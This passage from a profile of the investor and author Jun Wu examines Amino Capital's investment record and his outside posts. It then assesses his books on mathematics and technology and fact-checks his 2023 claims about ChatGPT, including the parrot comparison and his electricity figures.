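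The American regulatory record starts too late to clarify Wu's work as an investor. FINTRX's *AMINO CAPITAL MANAGEMENT COMPANY, LLC*, a commercial profile of the firm, dates its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission to 17 March 2021 and lists only two contacts, Li and Zhu.

### Data that rivals can't copy

Amino says it invests in companies with a "data moat" and a "network effect". A company has a data moat if its customers generate useful information that competitors cannot get. The company uses this information to improve its product, which attracts more customers, who generate more data. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as others join, as a video-call service does.

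Amino has backed Weee!, an online grocer specialising in Asian food, and Zhu sits on the grocer's board. Weee! can see from its orders what people in each area buy and how often, so it can stock the right food and waste less. A new competitor would have to learn this from scratch. The network effect is weaker, because shoppers gain little directly from one another, although more orders in a neighbourhood make each delivery cheaper.

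This approach partly matches Wu's 2008 advice, since both favour businesses that can grow quickly at low cost. But Wu wanted founders to have something revolutionary, and in his invented company, patents kept competitors away. VCBeast's *Larry Li* describes Li as preferring companies that use existing technology to build up their own data.

### The firm's record and Wu's part in it

AMINO Capital (2025) reported in a November press release that it had over $1 billion in assets and had made hundreds of investments. It claimed 35 successful exits, meaning it could sell its stake or the company had gone public, and more than 20 "unicorns", start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion. HKU gives earlier figures of 25 exits and 17 unicorns. Both sources list the online bank Chime, the website builder Webflow and the business software company Rippling.

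Outside counts are somewhat lower. PipelineRoad, using Crunchbase's data, records 181 investments in 153 companies, with 26 exits and a latest deal in 2026. Such databases often miss small early investments, so Amino's figures may still be right. Wu wrote in 2008 that a third of the 500 or so companies backed by the venture firm NEA had gone public and another third had been acquired. About 17% of Amino's companies have exited by PipelineRoad's count, but NEA is decades older and Wu chose it as an exceptional case.

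The number of unicorns is also a poor measure of profit. In Wu's own example, one company returned 125 times the money to its first investors and five times to those in the last private round. Amino invests at several stages, with cheques from $100,000 to $10 million according to VCBeast, and it led only 31 of its 181 investments according to PipelineRoad. Without knowing when it bought each stake and at what price, we can't work out how well it did. The sizes of most of its funds are unclear. KANDO's *Amino Capital* gives sizes for only two, which were special funds of $4.5 million in 2016 and $3 million in 2017.

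None of these sources connects a particular investment to Wu. SVIEF credits him with investing in more than 90 start-ups, but that is probably the firm's total, because SVOD credits Sue Xu with more than 80 investments since 2012. SVIEF's undated profile lists a book he published in 2016, so it dates from that year or later.

Wu's role in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. AMINO Capital's 2025 press release, which announces software for tracking start-ups, quotes Li and mentions a partner who invented Google's image search, evidently Zhu, but doesn't name Wu. He isn't one of FINTRX's two contacts for the firm either. These omissions don't prove that he had left, since FINTRX also omits Xu, who is a managing partner. But there is no good evidence that Wu was choosing investments in those years.

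### Outside posts

SVIEF also lists Wu as a member of the national advisory board of Johns Hopkins's Whiting School of Engineering, a distinguished visiting professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a director of the Chinese publisher CITIC Press and an adviser to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It gives no dates for these positions, so some may have ended.

SVIEF is a first-hand source only for his chairmanship of SVIEF. The evidence for the other four posts is SVIEF's profile of him, without confirmation from the institutions. The Johns Hopkins post is plausible because the university had him speak at its 2023 commencement, but that doesn't show that he sat on a board.

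## How did he become a popular author, and what has he told readers about AI?

Wu began his writing career on Google's Chinese blog, where the first of his essays on "the beauty of mathematics" (数学之美) appeared on 3 April 2006. The editors promised a regular series on how mathematics helps computers to search for information and handle language. By 28 November he had reached the seventeenth essay.

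Wu argued in the first essay that researchers, encouraged by the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on formal languages, had spent decades trying to teach computers the rules of grammar and had got almost nowhere. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already proposed treating language mathematically, but computers weren't fast enough to process the necessary text until the 1970s. Wu was still making this argument in 2023.

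### How he explains an idea

In the essay of 23 August 2006, a good example of his method, Wu discussed whether research should be thorough or simple by describing two people. Michael Collins, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written a parser as a doctoral student, and it was the best in the world for a long time because he had studied every detail of the problem. Eric Brill, Wu's first mentor in America, always looked for the simplest method that might work.

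Brill and Wu had used Brill's approach for tagging, but here Wu explains it with turning pinyin into characters, a task familiar to anyone who types Chinese. Suppose someone types *changshi*, meaning 常识, "common sense".

1. The program replaces each syllable with its most common character. For *chang* that is 长, "long", so the first attempt is 长识, which is wrong.
2. The program lists possible corrections that depend on the context. One of them is to change 长 to 常 if the next character is 识.
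3. It tests the rules and keeps the useful ones, as the tagger did, then repeats the second and third steps until it finds no more.

Wu sums up the second step as 去伪存真, "discard the false and keep the true", and the third as 去粗取精, "discard the coarse and keep the fine". Most Chinese readers would know both phrases from Mao's essay *On Practice*. Wu doesn't explain how the program decides that a rule is useful, but the natural test is to count errors and keep a rule that, for example, corrects 40 and introduces three.

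Wu tells readers much less about Collins's parser. He calls the mathematics beautiful and compares Collins's thesis to a good novel, but never explains how the program works. He illustrates the drawback of thoroughness from his own experience. When he tried to adapt the source code Collins had given him, he found so many details that he could hardly improve it. Wu clearly admires simplicity more. But he also mentions that the engineer who finally beat the part-of-speech tagger he had built with Brill used the same method and took far more care over the details, which supports Collins's approach.

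In other essays he relies on comparisons with everyday life. *数学之美 系列十七* (2006) is about search spam, the first thing he worked on at Google. Early spammers filled their pages with lists of camera brands, in tiny type or in the same colour as the background. Once links began to count towards a page's ranking, people built hundreds of empty websites and sold links from them. Wu points out that link sellers need many customers to stay in business, which makes them easier to detect, just as a forged banknote is easier to trace when many copies are in circulation. He also writes that Matt Cutts had started on the problem a few months before him. Wu's official biography, however, credits him and unnamed colleagues with opening up the field.

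Some essays have hardly any mathematics. In his portrait of Frederick Jelinek, Wu preferred to tell the story of an ordinary man rather than list Jelinek's achievements. Jelinek's father died in a concentration camp. In 1949 the family moved to America, where his mother sold pastries and he went to work in a factory at fourteen or fifteen. He gave up on law because of his accent and on medicine because of the fees. He chose electrical engineering at MIT because the school offered him a full scholarship, and he met Shannon there.

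### *On Top of Tides*

On 17 July 2007 Wu started a second series, 浪潮之巅 ("On Top of Tides"), about the rise and fall of technology companies. The blog's editor admitted being surprised that a scientist followed business. Wu argued that a few lucky companies end up on the crest of a technological wave and can then drift forward for ten years or more, even if they do nothing. One wave won't keep a company great for ever, but he thought it was enough for a person's lifetime.

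He began with the telephone company AT&T, where he had been an intern about ten years earlier. He disagreed with what he described as the common view that its decline began in 1984, when American antitrust law forced it to give up local calls. After that, he wrote, AT&T was still almost the only supplier of equipment to the local companies, controlled most of the long-distance market, and had revenue of nearly $70 billion in 1994. He ended the instalment by asking what had really brought the company down.

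Wu's approach works well as business history but is a poor test of the theory about waves, because he chose companies that had already succeeded, from AT&T and IBM to Yahoo and Google. To know how far a wave carries a company, we would also need to count the firms that caught the same waves and failed.

The series was still running in January 2009, when Wu wrote about Stanford University. He thought that Stanford taught undergraduates less well than Princeton or Berkeley, but that they would still learn more there. He drew on John Newman, a nineteenth-century English churchman who believed that bright young people living together would educate one another even without professors. Wu complained that when he discussed web browsers with doctoral students at MIT, they brought up an obscure one built into a text editor. At Stanford, he thought, a computer scientist might have to discuss browsers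 with a doctor in plain language, and would learn what doctors wanted from them. Wu admitted that he was no expert on education, and he offered little evidence beyond anecdotes. He returned to the subject in his 2015 book on universities.

### The books and their readers

According to Wu's publisher, the mathematics essays drew more than a million clicks, and he rewrote almost all of them for the book so that non-specialists could follow. The publisher also says that the first edition won the eighth Wenjin Book Award, given by the National Library of China. It says that the second edition, which came out in 2014, added material on big data and machine learning, and that the third added chapters on blockchain, quantum communication and the mathematical limits of AI.

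The official biography goes further and says his blogs had more than two million followers between 2006 and 2010. That figure is doubtful if it means regular readers, because two million of them should have produced far more than about a million clicks, even allowing for the second series. The biography calls his books bestsellers without giving sales figures, and lists two more national prizes without naming the winning books.

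John D. Cook, a data privacy consultant, reviewed the English edition of Wu's book, *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science*, for the Mathematical Association of America in December 2018. He thought the book was much narrower than its title and suggested "Applications of Probability to Natural Language Processing" instead. He had expected examples from across computer science, such as the use of Fibonacci numbers in sorting. The contents list mostly supports his view, although it includes chapters on cryptography, web crawlers and route-finding. Cook also found that the eight- or nine-page chapters still felt like blog posts and didn't go deep, but he recognised that this was deliberate. He considered the book valuable within its speciality, particularly for its Chinese examples, and trusted Wu's account of how search engines work, partly because of Wu's career. He got some of that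 career slightly wrong, describing Wu as a research scientist at Google four years after Wu had left, and repeated the claim that Wu developed Google's Chinese, Japanese and Korean search.

*On Top of Tides* also became a book and reached its fourth edition in 2019. Yang Wei, a reader at Sichuan University, recommended it to the university's library users as lively and thoughtful. Yang noted that every edition had scored above 9.0 out of 10 on Douban, a Chinese review site. By then Wu was writing on much broader subjects. His other titles include 文明之光 ("The Light of Civilisation"), a general history of technology, and books of advice such as 见识 ("Insight") and 态度 ("Attitude"). He also wrote a paid column, 硅谷来信 ("Letters from Silicon Valley"), for the Chinese learning app Dedao.

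### *The Era of Intelligence*

Wu's main book about AI is 智能时代 ("The Era of Intelligence"), published in 2016. His Taiwanese publisher presents it as a guide to a fourth industrial revolution, following those of steam, electricity and the computer. The publisher says the new era began when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. The book's formula is that an existing industry plus AI makes a new industry.

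The publisher's examples use the term "AI" very loosely. One is Israeli agriculture, where computers control drip irrigation in places with only 200 millimetres of rain a year. Another is the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team that used data analysis and won 73 of its 82 games in a season. A computer can open a valve on a timer, and a coach can study shooting statistics, without any machine intelligence. The publisher also falsely claims that the carmaker Tesla never hires production workers, when it employed thousands of them.

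The Taiwanese edition has a frightening subtitle, in which the top 2% of people control the world and the other 98% face elimination. The mainland title has nothing like it. Publishers often write such subtitles, so it is weak evidence of what Wu believed. The subtitle also goes well beyond the idea that 2% of people will gain the most from AI, since the rest could still gain something. The publisher's own figures don't support it either, as the blurb cites a World Economic Forum forecast that five million jobs would disappear by 2020, a small fraction of one per cent of the world's workforce.

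### The ChatGPT talk

On 3 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wu gave a livestreamed talk about it. The fullest account is *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*, an English summary from 21CTO, a Chinese community for software developers. The wording is therefore not Wu's, and some details are imprecise. For example, the summary says he trained a model in the 1990s on twenty "super-computers", but in his 2006 essay he described them as Sun workstations.

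Wu wanted to calm people down, so he told the story of Columbus, who used a lunar eclipse he knew was coming to frighten Jamaicans into giving him food. In Wu's view, people panic when they don't understand what causes something. He also said that Americans had largely stopped discussing ChatGPT while China was still excited about it. dbaplus Community's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution* and Programmer DD's *Why ChatGPT Sparks Panic and What Its Real Technical Foundations Are* include the same point. Wu was wrong about America, where OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than three weeks earlier and an open letter calling for a pause in training stronger systems was in the news.

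His technical argument was that ChatGPT is a language model, and that Jelinek's team at IBM had built the first one in 1972. He said the mathematics had stayed the same and the improvement came from more computing power, more data and better training methods. His own model in the 1990s had six million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He put ChatGPT's at about 200 billion, some 33,000 times as many. In 2006 he had described Shannon's work the same way, as an old idea that became usable once machines could run it.

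He was right about the basic task, since a modern model still assigns probabilities to the next word. But he understated what changed. Using a thousand words of context required neural networks that learn which parts of a long text matter, because a trigram model could not have used that much context even with more computers. Jelinek's models also had no equivalent of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further stage of ChatGPT's training noted in a June 2023 article in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀*. In this stage, people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the model to score better with that program.

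Whether this amounts to a revolution depends partly on how the word is defined. The same article calls GPT-3, the 2020 model on which ChatGPT built, a milestone in the history of human technology. Wen Yi, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was closer to Wu's view. In an interview published as Antai College of Economics and Management's *Wen Yi* (2023), he called ChatGPT a milestone of the third industrial revolution rather than the start of a fourth. Neither source was a reply to Wu. Wu's position had also become more cautious than the sales pitch for his 2016 book, though he could consistently believe that AI as a whole would transform industry and that ChatGPT was only one more step.

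### Can a parrot prove a theorem?

Wu claimed that ChatGPT assembles its answers from existing text and creates no new knowledge, like a parrot repeating what it has heard. He showed two poems that a computer had written after training on Tang dynasty poetry. The program broke the old poems into short runs of characters and counted them. After 明月 ("bright moon"), it might add 光 ("light") as a likely next character, then continue from there. Wu said someone could write such a program in a couple of days. It works well because Tang poems have a fixed form, and he thought ChatGPT was good at weekly reports and financial articles for the same reason. He also showed an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" that Google's question-answering system had produced in 2014.

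The poems are weak evidence for the parrot comparison, because a poem can be new as a whole even though every short run of characters in it may come from an old one. A new poem isn't new knowledge, though, so the harder test is whether a machine can discover something that people didn't know.

By 2026 AI systems had passed that test in mathematics. Deng Yu (邓煜), a Fields medallist at the University of Chicago, discussed the results in a lecture that October, published as *菲尔兹奖得主邓煜谈AI数学证明* (2026). An AI company had just released more than 700 papers on over 300 problems. A month earlier, it had published a proof about a version of the Navier-Stokes problem that includes an outside force. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Deng had looked at several of the new papers and considered a good part of the work major progress.

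Deng did find some truth in Wu's view. Most of the proofs depended on a deep understanding that mathematicians already had, and some directly followed a human line of thought. More than one mathematician had given ideas to an AI model and then, a few weeks later, seen a very similar proof in the company's release. That looks a lot like parroting, and Deng wanted a traceable system for giving people credit. But in other cases the AI had cleverly combined techniques from different fields or developed new techniques from existing ideas. Even a proof built entirely from known methods establishes something nobody knew before, so Wu's claim fails as a general statement about language models, though he was talking about the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was much weaker.

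The same evidence is also relevant to Wu's forecast about jobs. He expected AI to threaten people who merely repackage information, such as makers of short videos, and thought that original researchers were fairly safe. But Deng sees no hope of matching AI's speed, even in research. A mathematician can spend months on an approach that fails, while thousands of AI agents can try many approaches at once. Deng still expects people to choose the direction and leave much of the trial and error and technical detail to AI. Like Wu, he advises people to treat AI as a tool, but Wu distinguished too sharply between repackagers and researchers.

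### Electricity and money

Wu also said that training a large language model could use as much electricity as 3,000 Teslas driving 200,000 miles each. An electric car uses roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, so his comparison implies

$$3{,}000 \times 200{,}000 \times 0.3 = 180{,}000{,}000 \text{ kWh} = 180 \text{ GWh}$$

GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* gives an estimate of about 1,300 megawatt-hours, or 1.3 GWh, for a model like GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, close to the 200 billion that Wu gave for ChatGPT, so the two are comparable. His figure is about 140 times too high, and 22 Teslas would have been more accurate. GZERO Media warned that GPT-4 and its successors could use far more energy than GPT-3, but Wu was describing the first ChatGPT.

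His comparison also leaves out the electricity that a model uses after training. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) puts a typical query at about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the figure that people usually quote. At that rate, the electricity needed to train GPT-3 would power more than four billion queries, which isn't very many for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Wu's last prediction was that the main winners from AI would be the companies selling computing power and cloud services, not ordinary users, because so few organisations could afford to train a model. He was right that training is expensive, but the people who build models have done very well too. While GPT-4 was still its current model, OpenAI agreed a deal that valued it at $80 billion and let its employees sell their shares, GZERO Media reported. Wu was also thinking mainly about who gets paid,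 but users can benefit without selling anything, as a mathematician does by handing an AI the tedious steps of a proof.
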